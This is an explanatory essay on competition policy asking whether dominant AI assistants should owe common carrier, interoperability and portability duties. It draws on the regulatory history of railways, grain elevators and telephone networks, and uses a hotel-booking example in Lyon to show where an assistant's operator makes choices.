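# Should dominant AI assistants carry common carrier or interoperability duties?

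## AI assistants as go-betweens, and the duties proposed for them

An AI assistant is software that answers a user in ordinary language and acts for that user in other companies' services. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People first used these products to ask questions and draft text. Increasingly, they also use them to find sellers, sort email, book travel and pay, which puts the assistant between the user and the shop, bank or airline. This position is the agent layer. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and sets its terms. A service is anything the assistant reaches on the user's behalf, such as a shop, app or website.

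Lawmakers have required powerful go-betweens such as railways and telephone companies to act as common carriers, which must serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms. There is now a debate in competition policy over whether the operators of the largest AI assistants should owe similar duties, different ones, or none beyond existing law. The debate became more pressing during 2026. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released products since mid-year that let ordinary consumers hand over tasks as well as ask questions.

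### Booking a hotel through an assistant

Suppose a user attending a conference in Lyon asks an assistant to find a hotel near the venue that isn't too expensive and book it for two nights. Carrying out this request takes about six steps, and the assistant's operator has choices to make at each one.

The request leaves out the dates, the address and the price, so the assistant first has to look for them in the user's context, which is the information available to it at that moment, such as the calendar, the inbox, the phone's location and the page open on the screen. The operator decides how the assistant should interpret "not too expensive" and which of these sources to connect, but the user has to give permission and the maker of the phone or email program has to allow access. An operator that owns those products doesn't need another company to give it access. Colville lists 29 Google products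 with ties to Gemini, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and a hotel search service.

Although its training data may contain the names of hotels in Lyon, the assistant next has to look up current vacancies and prices. It can search the web, query a company under contract with the operator, or open an app that a travel company has built to run inside the assistant, as Booking.com has done for ChatGPT. The operator picks the search index and the partners, and sets the conditions for apps. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) how an operator could misuse this freedom by refusing a company's app, restricting what users may do with it, or admitting only companies that do not compete with the operator's own products. The authority presents these as risks and does not accuse anyone. One company that answered its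 consultation pointed out that users still had to name the app they wanted, whereas the model itself picked the merchant in shopping answers.

The assistant then draws up a shortlist. A user looking for a hotel in Lyon will probably see only three or four of the city's many hotels. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, the operator's written instructions to the model set how many offers appear and in what form. A page of search results shows about ten links and has more pages behind it, even if few people open them. A hotel left off an assistant's shortlist is invisible unless the user asks for more. The operator has the most discretion at this stage, and outsiders see the least of how it is used. Many online sellers told the authority that they could not work out what determines their visibility, and when the authority put shopping and travel questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, the two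 drew on largely different websites. Money may also play a part. Operators told the authority that advertising runs on a separate system and cannot influence the answer, but the inquiry produced no equivalent assurance about commercial partnerships.

To make the booking, the assistant has to access a travel site or the hotel's own system as the user. The service now decides much of what happens, since it can allow automated visitors, set terms for them or block them. The assistant's operator still chooses whether the assistant identifies itself as automated or appears to be a person using a browser.

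Handling payment involves commercial choices about which cards or wallets to accept, whether to charge the hotel a commission, and when to stop and ask the user to confirm. In July 2026, the assistants on sale in France still sent users to the merchant's site to pay. This is unlikely to last, given the products released since. Some companies in the French consultation expected travel to be among the first sectors in which assistants complete whole purchases.

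Finally, the assistant updates its memory, which consists of the saved facts, past conversations and inferred preferences it keeps about a user between sessions. From this booking it might keep the price the user accepted, and that the user wanted a quiet room and travels alone. The user's next request can then be shorter and the answer better. The operator decides what to keep and whether, and in what form, the user can take it elsewhere. The hotel learns less than it would from a booking on its own website, where it could watch a visitor compare rooms and hesitate over a price. Through an assistant, it may receive little more than the reservation.

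### Four duties, owed in two directions

A duty to serve obliges a business to take any customer who asks and accepts its reasonable terms. An assistant's operator would owe this duty mainly to services. A small hotel that met the technical conditions could enter the pool from which the assistant chooses, even without a contract with the operator, but it would not be guaranteed a place on the shortlist. The duty could also prevent the operator from turning users away without good reason.

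Nondiscrimination governs how services in the pool are treated. It is the duty to treat similar customers or services alike, including those that compete with one's own products, and an operator would again owe it to services. The typical breach is self-preferencing, which means favouring one's own service in access, ranking or recommendation. If Gemini ranked Google's hotel search above a rival travel site offering the same room for less, the rival would have a complaint.

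Interoperability is the ability of different companies' systems to exchange information and act on it. An assistant's operator could have a duty to interoperate with services, by accepting bookings through a common interface, and with rival assistants, by letting them continue a task that its own assistant had begun. Telephone law imposes a narrower, related duty called interconnection, which requires one network to link with another so that their users can reach each other.

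Portability is the user's ability to move data from one provider to another in usable form. In the hotel example, the most important data is the assistant's memory. A rival operator benefits only if the user decides to move. One difference from interoperability is that a provider can satisfy a portability duty by handing over a copy of the data, while interoperability requires a connection that keeps working.

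All four can also run the other way, from phones, messaging services and shops towards assistants.

| Duty | What an operator would owe | What phones, messaging services and shops would owe |
|---|---|---|
| To serve | Consider any hotel that meets reasonable conditions | Admit any assistant that meets reasonable conditions |
| Nondiscrimination | Judge hotels and travel sites by the same criteria, the operator's own included | Give rival assistants the access that the company's own assistant enjoys |
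| Interoperability | Accept bookings and handovers through common interfaces | Let an assistant read the calendar or complete a booking when the user asks |
| Portability | Release the user's memory in a form a rival can use | Release the user's messages or booking history in a form an assistant can use |

Most law so far concerns the right-hand column. In October 2025, Meta's messaging service WhatsApp introduced terms that excluded assistants competing with Meta's own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms that December, and in June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to restore rivals' access at least until the Commission finishes its investigation. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places standing obligations on gatekeepers, large companies that the Commission designates because businesses rely on their platforms to reach customers. Some of those obligations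 already apply to AI features in gatekeepers' products, but the Autorité de la concurrence notes that the Commission had not designated any AI service in its own right as of July 2026.

Access to online shops is more disputed. Amazon has blocked assistants from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the smaller Perplexity, which it accuses of disguising its assistant to get in. Amazon argues that a site must be able to see and monitor automated visitors to protect its customers' data and shopping experience. Perplexity replies that Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue at the expense of users' rights. In March 2026, a US court barred Perplexity's assistant from making purchases on Amazon, but as of that July the order was on hold pending an appeal.

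An argument for one column does not carry over to the other. Even if a phone maker should admit rival assistants, it does not follow that an assistant should admit every hotel. The two aims can also conflict. Opening WhatsApp to ChatGPT weakens Meta's control over a route to users, but it also gives the largest assistant more reach, which is what worries those who want duties on operators. Several companies would fall in both columns. Google runs Gemini and the Android phone system, and Amazon runs a shop and the assistant Alexa+.

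### What "dominant" could mean

Duties this heavy make sense only for companies that others cannot easily avoid, so it matters what makes an assistant dominant. The usual evidence is its share of users. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, a term it uses broadly to include assistants that only converse. It took the figure from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the firm's headline measure counts unique users across mobile apps and the web.

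ChatGPT accounts for 46.4% of the total, Gemini for 27.7% and Claude for 10.3%. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), they had more than 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million monthly users, respectively. These numbers imply a total of roughly 2.4 billion, which probably counts people once for each assistant they use. ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time only in March.

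Other measures rank the leaders differently. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude, which has grown largely through the web, is not in that top three. The companies' own counts also differ. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in March, and Google announced in May that Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users, over a third more than Sensor Tower's estimate. Every measure shows a concentrated market with ChatGPT at or near the top, but the 84% is a weaker guide to which other operators a law should cover.

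A company's share of use also differs from its control of the channels through which assistants reach people, such as phones, browsers, office software and messaging. Meta's assistant falls within the remaining 16%, yet Meta controls WhatsApp, which has some 3 billion users. OpenAI has the largest share but no phone system or messaging network of comparable reach. In 2024 it arranged for Apple to build ChatGPT into Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, but according to press reports it was disappointed by how few users this brought. Apple has since turned to Google's models for the new Siri. Google is strong in both share and channels, since more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use Android and phone makers can preinstall Gemini on it. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* presents ChatGPT's falling share as a sign that such channels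 now matter more than the quality of the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples, since both grew large without controlling such channels.

The right remedy depends on where the power lies. If it lies in the channels, duties owed to assistants address it directly, while duties on every large assistant would burden OpenAI for power it lacks. If it lies in the user's reliance on one assistant, opening the phones does little for the hotel in Lyon. An operator controls access to a user who consults no other assistant, even if its overall market share is small. For now, many people use several assistants, which limits that control. One person also gains nothing directly when another chooses ChatGPT, whereas telephone subscribers gained from each new subscriber. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that lock-in would grow if users settled on a single assistant and could not take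 their data with them.

Assistants are also still far from dominant when measured by how much services depend on them. Less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites comes directly from assistants. *AI agents*, the English summary of an opinion by France's Autorité de la concurrence, says the figure could reach between 20% and 25% by 2030, but the full opinion attributes the upper end to estimates by some of the companies the authority consulted. In the first half of 2024, by comparison, French shopping sites got about 39% of their traffic from unpaid search results and about 48% from visitors who went straight to the site. A shop that assistants ignored in 2026 would therefore lose few visits. Early results for sales inside an assistant are also unimpressive. PPC Land, a trade publication, relays a report that Walmart's checkout within ChatGPT converted shoppers into buyers at a third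 of the rate of ordinary links to its site.

However, traffic will become a worse measure as assistants improve. If an assistant completes the Lyon booking itself, the hotel may gain a guest who never visited its website. A regulator that waited for referrals to reach some threshold could miss the change it was watching for, and would do better to count completed purchases.

None of these figures establishes dominance in the legal sense, which requires a finding that a particular company is dominant in a defined market. The French opinion makes no such finding, and a combined share for three competitors could not show that any one of them is dominant.

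### Four positions

Advocates of common carriage want the largest operators to admit every service on reasonable and equal terms. They argue that businesses will soon be unable to reach customers without these operators.

Supporters of interoperability give priority to connection and portability, so that users can leave and rivals can enter. They rely on the resulting competition to discipline the choices each assistant makes.

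Supporters of a duty of loyalty want the law to require an assistant's operator to act in the user's interest rather than its own. Under this duty, the assistant would book the hotel that suits the traveller best, even if that means treating hotels unequally.

Opponents of new duties argue that existing law can deal with proven abuses and that the market is changing too fast for rules modelled on older industries. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, questions the assumption that AI markets will develop as earlier digital platforms did.

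## What the law required of railways and telephone companies

Supporters of common carriage and interoperability both cite railways and telephones, where lawmakers tried most of the duties now proposed for AI assistants. The older duties protected customers, such as farmers shipping grain. Later duties also required network owners to deal with their rivals, and courts and regulators had far more trouble with those.

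### Inns, ferries and carriers

In 1348 an English royal court held a ferryman liable for the death of a mare after he overloaded his boat. The mare's owner had no sealed contract and the ferryman had used no force, so under the rules of the time the claim should have failed. *Off the Rails*, Ray's 2024 history of common carrier law, describes how later judges built on the case, reasoning that anyone who offered a trade to the public had implicitly promised to do it with care, even if no customer had asked for a promise.

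This principle once covered surgeons, tailors and blacksmiths. By the nineteenth century only innkeepers and common carriers still owed special duties. They had to serve anyone who asked and could pay, and they had to compensate customers for lost goods even if nobody could show they had been careless.

The duties protected people on the road, who were in a weak position. In 1835 an innkeeper defended turning a man away after midnight on a Sunday, and the judge replied that late at night was when a traveller most needed an inn. Carriers were strictly liable for goods because a carrier could conspire with robbers, and the owner would have no way to prove it.

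Anyone wrongly refused could sue for damages, but the duty had limits. A carrier could decline goods when it had no room, and a steamboat owner could refuse passengers who made disturbances. The duty did not depend on having a monopoly, and Ray finds no sign that courts ever excused an innkeeper because there was another inn nearby. A Georgia court did exempt a health resort in 1849, because its guests came for a season and could agree on terms in advance.

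A second group of businesses came under similar duties because they had accepted special rights from the state. In 1810 the London Dock Company had the sole legal right to store imported wine in the port before the importer paid tax on it. English judges ruled that while this monopoly lasted, the company could charge no more than a reasonable rent. American courts applied the same reasoning to gas and water companies that laid pipes under public streets, and to railways that used the state's power to take private land. In 1874 a New Jersey court held that a railway granted this power could not favour some shippers over others in its rates.

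### Grain elevators and railway rates

The owners of Chicago's grain elevators had received no such grant and had built the elevators with their own money. An elevator was a large warehouse with steam machinery that lifted grain out of railway cars and later poured it into ships. By 1874 nine firms controlled all fourteen, and grain from seven or eight western states had to pass through them on its way east. Each January the firms published the storage prices they had agreed among themselves.

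In 1871 Illinois passed a law requiring the largest grain elevators to obtain a licence, publish their rates every January and charge everyone the same. It capped the storage price at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. The state's 1870 constitution already required railways to deliver grain to any elevator their tracks could reach, and to let elevators connect to those tracks. A firm called Munn & Scott ignored the cap, took out no licence and was fined $100.

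In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a grain elevator firm argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state's cap on its rates took its property without due process of law. Chief Justice Waite held that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as that use continues. He reasoned that the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed. He said the legislature should decide whether the cap was wise. The Court ruled against the firm by seven to two, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

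Railways competed for long journeys between cities but often faced no competition on short local ones. They gave rebates to large shippers and charged farmers, who had less to ship, the full rate. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1886 that state laws could not control railways that crossed state lines, and Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following year. The text, in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, targets these practices in several ways.

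All rates had to be "reasonable and just". Section 2 prohibited a railway from charging one customer more than another for "a like and contemporaneous service" in substantially similar circumstances, whether openly or through a rebate. Section 3 banned any undue preference for a person, company, place or type of traffic. Section 4 prohibited charging more in total for a short trip than for a longer one that included it, unless the new Interstate Commerce Commission allowed an exception.

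Section 6 made breaches easier to detect. Every railway had to print its rates, display them in its stations and file them with the Commission. It could lower a rate at once but had to give ten days' notice before raising one. If the published rate for a carload of wheat was $30 and the railway quietly returned $10 to a large mill, a farmer who had paid $30 could now prove a breach by showing that the mill had paid less than the published price, without having to show that $30 was unreasonable.

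An injured customer could complain to the Commission or sue for damages and legal costs, but not both. Deliberate violations carried fines of up to $5,000. The Commission could also demand company records.

The Act was not very effective, according to the National Archives, partly because it was hard to determine which rates were discriminatory. Two shipments could differ in distance, volume, season and risk, and a railway could cite any of these to justify different prices. Congress spent the next two decades strengthening the law. The Elkins Act of 1903 made shippers liable for accepting rebates, along with the railways that gave them, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. The Hepburn Act of 1906 allowed the Commission to set maximum rates and gave its decisions the force of law.

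### The telephone as a common carrier

Congress applied the railway model to wire and radio communication in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of the Act covers common carriers. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to keep its charges and practices just and reasonable. It also lets the FCC order one carrier to connect with another when that serves the public interest. Section 202 prohibits unjust or unreasonable discrimination between customers who buy a like service. It also prohibits undue preference for any person, group or place.

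The law prohibits only unjust or unreasonable discrimination, so a telephone company may charge a business more than a household, or give a discount for volume, if it can justify the difference. Like the railways, telephone companies originally had to file their prices and conditions in a public schedule, called a tariff, and keep to them.

For most of the next half-century, these rules applied to AT&T, a company with few rivals. It owned the Bell telephone companies and supplied most local service in the United States, nearly all long-distance service and the telephones themselves. The requirements of fair prices and equal treatment helped AT&T's customers but did little for companies that wanted to compete with it.

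### Making a network owner deal with rivals

Section 3 of the 1887 Act required railways to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms, but it did not require them to share their tracks or terminals. A railway shut out of a terminal therefore had to rely on antitrust law, the American name for competition law, for help.

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railways had bought the two railway bridges and the ferry system that carried trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis, along with the terminals that served them. The river and the surrounding hills made it impractical for other railways to build their own crossings. The Supreme Court ordered the owners to admit any other railway as a co-owner on reasonable terms, and to let railways that did not want a share use the facilities on equal terms. The Court could instead have broken up the combination,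 but that would have lost the convenience of a single terminal system. The case involved competitors acting together, so it was not clear authority for making a single company share something it had built by itself.

In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC struck down an AT&T tariff rule that banned customers from attaching devices AT&T had not supplied. The Carterfone was a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so someone on a remote oilfield could talk to a person on the telephone network. After the decision, AT&T could exclude only equipment that would harm the network.

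AT&T then required customers with outside equipment to rent a protective unit from AT&T, which kept rival manufacturers at a disadvantage. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this arrangement with published technical standards, and customers could plug in any device that met them. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) credits such interventions with encouraging innovation in neighbouring markets and eventually helping to make the internet possible. It took most of a decade, and a set of engineering rules in addition to the principle, before customers could easily buy a rival's telephone.

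MCI, a company that built microwave links between cities, needed more than a socket. Its calls could reach a customer's office only over the local wires of the Bell companies, and AT&T refused it some of the connections. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983) a federal appeals court set out four things that a rival must prove to obtain access to an essential facility:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
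3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met all four conditions. No regulator would have allowed MCI to dig up every city to lay a second set of local wires, and AT&T could offer no technical reason for the refusal. But the court found fault with the damages, which a jury had set at $600 million and the law had automatically tripled. A second jury awarded $37.8 million before tripling. MCI had sued in 1974, so its final award came more than a decade after the refusals.

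The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced this slow case-by-case method with standing duties. By then a settlement with the government had split AT&T from its local companies, but each local company still had a near-monopoly in its own region. Congress imposed heavier obligations on companies with more power. Every carrier had to interconnect with others, and every local telephone company also had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched (number portability).

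The established local companies also had to let rivals connect to their networks at any technically feasible point, with a quality at least equal to what they gave themselves. They had to lease out parts of those networks separately, which is known as unbundling. A newcomer could rent the copper wire that ran from the telephone exchange to a customer's home, attach it to its own equipment and sell service over it.

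Unbundling required regulated prices, since an owner could make a duty to share worthless by charging too much. The FCC based rents on what it would cost to provide a network element with the most efficient technology available, given the existing exchange locations. The established companies objected that rents calculated for a hypothetical network would not recover what they had spent on their existing ones. The Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002.

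Two years later, in *Verizon v. Trinko*, the Court limited what antitrust law could add to the telecommunications rules. Verizon had been slow to fill orders from rivals that leased parts of its New York network. It had already paid $3 million to the federal government and $10 million to the rivals under those rules. A law firm that bought local service from AT&T, one of the rivals, then brought an antitrust claim.

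The Court dismissed the antitrust claim. Breaching the 1996 Act's sharing duties did not in itself violate antitrust law, which generally leaves even a monopolist free to choose its business partners. The exceptions were narrow. One applied when a company ended a profitable arrangement it had voluntarily made with a rival. Justice Scalia's opinion gave three reasons for restraint: forced sharing may reduce the incentive to build, courts are poorly suited to setting prices and terms, and negotiations between rivals can turn into collusion.

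The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it here, because the doctrine has no role where a regulator can already order access. The Court therefore never overruled *MCI*, but a company that relies on it now has a much harder case. In American law, a dependable right to connect with a dominant network has to come from a statute.

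### The fight over broadband

Whether that statute covers internet access was disputed for a quarter of a century. The 1996 Act treats a company as a common carrier to the extent that it offers a "telecommunications service", which sends information of the user's choosing without changing it. A company is not a common carrier when it offers an "information service", which lets users do things such as store, process or retrieve information. Broadband has features of both kinds of service.

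Supporters of net neutrality wanted broadband providers to carry all websites without blocking or slowing any of them. A court ruled in 2014 that the FCC could impose this duty only on common carriers, so in 2015 the agency made broadband providers common carriers by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. It reclassified broadband as an information service in 2018 and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024.

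On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185*. The court had already put the order on hold while it heard the case. It held that a broadband provider offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to retrieve information that others have stored, even if the provider does not store or process anything itself. The FCC objected that on this reading a telephone company would also offer an information service, since callers obtain information from the people they call. The court replied that "information" in the statute means information held in recorded form, such as data on a computer, and that a telephone company only transmits what a speaker creates.

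The court could rely on the FCC's own statement to Congress in 1998 that internet access was an information service. But in 1998 customers usually reached an internet provider by dialling it over another company's telephone line. The companies that came to dominate broadband sold the line and the access together, and the FCC reclassified broadband partly in response to that change.

Even the 2024 order applied only a small part of Title II. The FCC waived rate regulation and tariffs, among other requirements, and kept the rules it thought necessary for net neutrality. Those rules depended on common carrier status, so they fell when the court rejected that status. Both sides in the case agreed that websites and search engines offer information services, which makes Title II an unpromising basis for regulating AI assistants.

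Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced in August that four groups that had supported the FCC's rules would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. One of the groups expects to bring the question to the Court in a later case because the ruling conflicts with decisions of two other appeals courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). State net neutrality laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

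### Who counts as a carrier

The 1934 and 1996 Acts define carriers for their own purposes. Outside such statutes, American judges and scholars have used three tests, which often lead to different conclusions.

Under the holding-out test, a business is a common carrier if it offers its services to everyone on standard terms. This would cover a bus line but not a haulier that negotiates each contract. Critics point out that a company can avoid carrier duties by announcing that it picks its customers. The public-interest test, which comes from *Munn*, covers businesses that affect the community at large, as almost every large business does. In 1934 the Supreme Court, in *Nebbia v. New York*, read "affected with a public interest" to mean only that the state may regulate the business, so the phrase could not distinguish carriers from other businesses. The market-power test depends on whether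 customers have a realistic alternative.

Ray argues that there were always two "tracks", each with its own reason for imposing duties, and that courts went wrong by looking for a single test. The first covered innkeepers and businesses that offered to carry people or goods for the public. The second covered companies that had accepted a franchise from the state, such as a legal monopoly, public money or the right to use public land. Railways belonged on both. Telegraph companies had to serve everyone because they needed public land for their wires. But the Supreme Court decided in 1894 that, because a telegram cannot be embezzled, they did not have to insure messages as a carrier insures goods.

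Ray argues that the duty came from accepting a government franchise, not from market power, though natural monopoly often explained why the government granted the franchise. He therefore thinks *Munn* misread the London Dock case, in which the law had created the monopoly.

The older sources are more mixed than this. In the passage that Waite quoted, the English judge said it was enough that the dock company had a "virtual monopoly" of the storage. By Ray's own account, the same judge suggested that the duty might end if importers could take their wine elsewhere, as one would expect if customers' lack of choice was the reason for the duty. Waite also cited a law from the reign of William and Mary that regulated carriers' prices because wagoners had combined to raise them. That was a statute, not a common law ruling, but it shows that concern about market power was part of carrier regulation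 long before *Munn*. Ray has better support for saying that American courts before *Munn* did not usually impose a carrier's duties on a business because of its size alone.

This history matters less when a legislature acts, because *Nebbia* left legislatures wide freedom to regulate prices and terms. The tests matter more when someone sues without a statute to rely on, or when a company claims that the duty violates its right to free speech. Texas and Florida called large social media platforms common carriers to defend laws restricting the removal of users' posts. One appeals court upheld the Texas law and another blocked most of Florida's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts in 2024, and the majority did not mention common carriers.

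Ray also points out that a common carrier owes equal treatment to its customers but not to its suppliers. A cable company must sell subscriptions to every household on equal terms, but common carrier law does not oblige it to carry every television channel, unless channels pay to be included and so become customers too. By the same reasoning, an internet provider could in most cases choose which websites to carry, even if it were a common carrier. It is also unclear whether the hotel in Lyon would be owed equal treatment, since it might be the assistant's customer, its supplier or neither.

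Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that there is a coherent body of common carriage law to revive. He separates three questions: who is a carrier, which rules should apply, and what limits free speech sets. The record supports him on the rules, which varied by industry. Innkeepers had to insure their guests' property, but telegraph companies did not have to insure messages. The FCC's 2024 order would have required broadband providers to carry all traffic but let them set their own prices. Anyone who proposes making AI assistants common carriers still has to say which of these duties the assistants would owe.

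### What portability and unbundling achieved

Number portability is the best-studied of the duties that helped customers leave. Networks used to route calls using the digits of the telephone number, which identified the company that served it. To make numbers portable, companies had to set up shared databases. When someone dials a number that has moved, the caller's network looks up the company that now serves it and routes the call there.

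It was unclear whether this would lower prices. A company can charge customers more when they cannot easily leave, but it also has a reason to offer low prices to new customers, who will find it just as hard to leave later. Economists therefore had to find out which effect was larger.

An early test of number portability came in May 1993, when the FCC let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed long-distance companies. Until then, the digits after 800 identified the company, so a business that switched would lose the number printed on all its catalogues. Brian Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, studied the prices that business customers paid around the change and found that margins on toll-free service fell. Before the change, companies had evidently gained more from charging captive customers than they had given up to attract new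 ones.

Mobile numbers became portable in the United States in November 2003. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, compared the prices of calling plans before and after. Within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. This pattern makes sense, because the people who used their phones most had the most to lose by changing their number. Mobile prices were already falling, so the estimates depend on separating the effect of portability from that trend. Still, both studies found effects in the same direction, and the effect in the mobile market was useful but modest.

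Unbundling produced a much longer argument. Its defenders expected newcomers to start by renting and then build their own networks as they gained customers. Its critics replied that nobody would build what they could rent cheaply, and that the owner would not improve a network if rivals could share the benefit. When the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's pricing method in 2002, it cited evidence that newcomers had invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000. Investment had therefore not stopped, but those years coincided with a boom in telecommunications shares, and it is impossible to tell from the total how much companies would have invested under other rules.

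The FCC itself soon cut back its unbundling rules. In 2003 it exempted most new fibre lines to homes, hoping that the local companies would build more of them. Within two years it had also stopped requiring those companies to lease out the switches that newcomers needed to serve households without building much equipment of their own.

European research gives a better comparison, because countries opened their networks at different times and to different degrees. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller, 2012) followed more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years. It found that stronger access rules reduced investment by the established companies and by each newcomer, although newcomers' combined investment rose because there were more of them. The study accounted for the possibility that regulators respond to investment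 as well as influence it, which a simple comparison between countries would miss.

*Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) uses detailed local data from across the United Kingdom to compare telephone exchanges that newcomers entered with those they did not. Entry increased the number of people with broadband only in the early years, but it had a lasting effect on quality because newcomers used better equipment on the rented lines to offer faster service than the established company.

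The two findings are compatible because sharing can discourage a company from laying new cable while improving what customers get from existing cable. The British study also found that competition from cable television companies, which had their own networks and no duty to share them, improved take-up and quality.

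## The case for common carrier duties

Interconnection and unbundling helped companies that wanted to compete with a network's owner. Advocates of common carriage for AI assistants worry more about businesses that don't want to build an assistant but will have to sell through one, as farmers had to ship by whichever railway ran past their land.

### Why sellers would depend on an assistant

A hotel in Lyon can refuse to pay a travel site's commission if the same traveller might find it through a search engine or a guidebook. But if the traveller asks one assistant and accepts its answer, the hotel has no other way to reach that person, while the assistant can easily recommend other hotels in the city. *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* (Sine, 2026) compares such businesses to suppliers competing for shelf space in grocery stores. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain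 names and so benefits when customers find businesses on the open web. Colville warns that the operator of a dominant assistant could charge merchants excessive commissions and favour partners and advertisers, until every seller had to pay to be seen.

These warnings apply more to small sellers than to large ones. Amazon can credibly threaten to turn assistants away because many shoppers would notice if their assistant could not buy from it. A family hotel has no such leverage, but common carrier duties on assistants would give it terms closer to those a large chain can negotiate, as the Interstate Commerce Act tried to do for farmers.

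An assistant can also exclude a seller without the seller noticing. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude models, in mid-2025, Windsurf knew at once that Anthropic had done it. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points out that such a company could instead slow a customer's service, which is harder to detect. Exclusion is even harder for the hotel to detect, because nobody tells it that an assistant considered it and chose another, and it cannot easily tell whether it lost bookings to an operator's policy or to bad reviews.

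Sellers cannot sue over an exclusion they do not know about, which is one reason to prefer standing duties to lawsuits after the fact. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue more generally in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance are likely to work better in AI markets than antitrust enforcement. Lawsuits can also be slow even when the exclusion is known. MCI knew exactly which connections AT&T had refused it, but still waited more than a decade for its final award.

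The most distinctive part of the argument is that users who tell an assistant to book a hotel room also delegate the comparison between hotels, which they could still make themselves from a page of search results. Suppose the operator steers a user to a room costing €10 more than an equally good one because the more expensive hotel pays a commission. The room is acceptable, and the user never learns about the other one. Customers normally discipline a business by leaving when it treats them badly, but this user has no reason to think that has happened.

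If that is right, competition between assistants may not solve the problem even when switching is easy. Colville does not go that far and accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily change assistants. The example also shows a limit of the carrier model. The user has lost €10 and the cheaper hotel has lost a booking, but a duty to treat hotels equally addresses the user's loss only indirectly.

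Rapid turnover among the leading AI companies weakens the case for the heaviest duties, such as price controls, because a company that expects to lose its lead has a reason to keep sellers' goodwill. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, on what businesses spend to use AI models. OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023, but two years later Anthropic had 40% and OpenAI 27%. Still, a company may not need to lead for long to exploit sellers. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that the result could be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader enjoys a monopolist's advantages for a few months before another replaces it. A hotel would gain little from a new leader every two years if each one could dictate terms.

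### What the advocates ask for

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They want to govern it partly through what they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities, the rules that legislatures developed for industries such as railways, telephones and electricity. They would borrow structural separation, which keeps a company that controls one layer from competing in another, along with nondiscrimination, open access, rate regulation and interoperability rules. They would combine these duties with industrial policy, cooperative governance and "public options", publicly provided alternatives to private services.

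They are mainly concerned with the oligopoly beneath the agent layer, which controls the chips, cloud services and models on which applications run. They classify ChatGPT as an application and describe the market for applications as apparently booming. Their reasons for acting early, including the danger that a company will favour its own products, also apply to assistants. Their evidence of concentration is harder to apply to assistants, because it concerns who supplies the technology and shows little about who controls a hotel's access to its guests.

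Ramzanali and Rajan would also regulate the model layer. Under their rule, a model provider could not unreasonably or unjustly discriminate in price, speed or quality between similarly situated users, and the provider's own applications would count as users. The rule closely follows the wording of the Communications Act of 1934. A provider could still refuse to serve terrorists and criminal groups, or slow down spammers.

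In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose a more specific rule. They would ban providers from cutting off customers for competing with them, from slowing rivals while speeding up their own applications, and from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality order.

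The Windsurf case shows why an explicit ban on cutting off competitors matters. Anthropic acted after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup, and an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Under the general rule, Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its chief competitor was not situated like other customers. An explicit ban would leave much less room for that argument.

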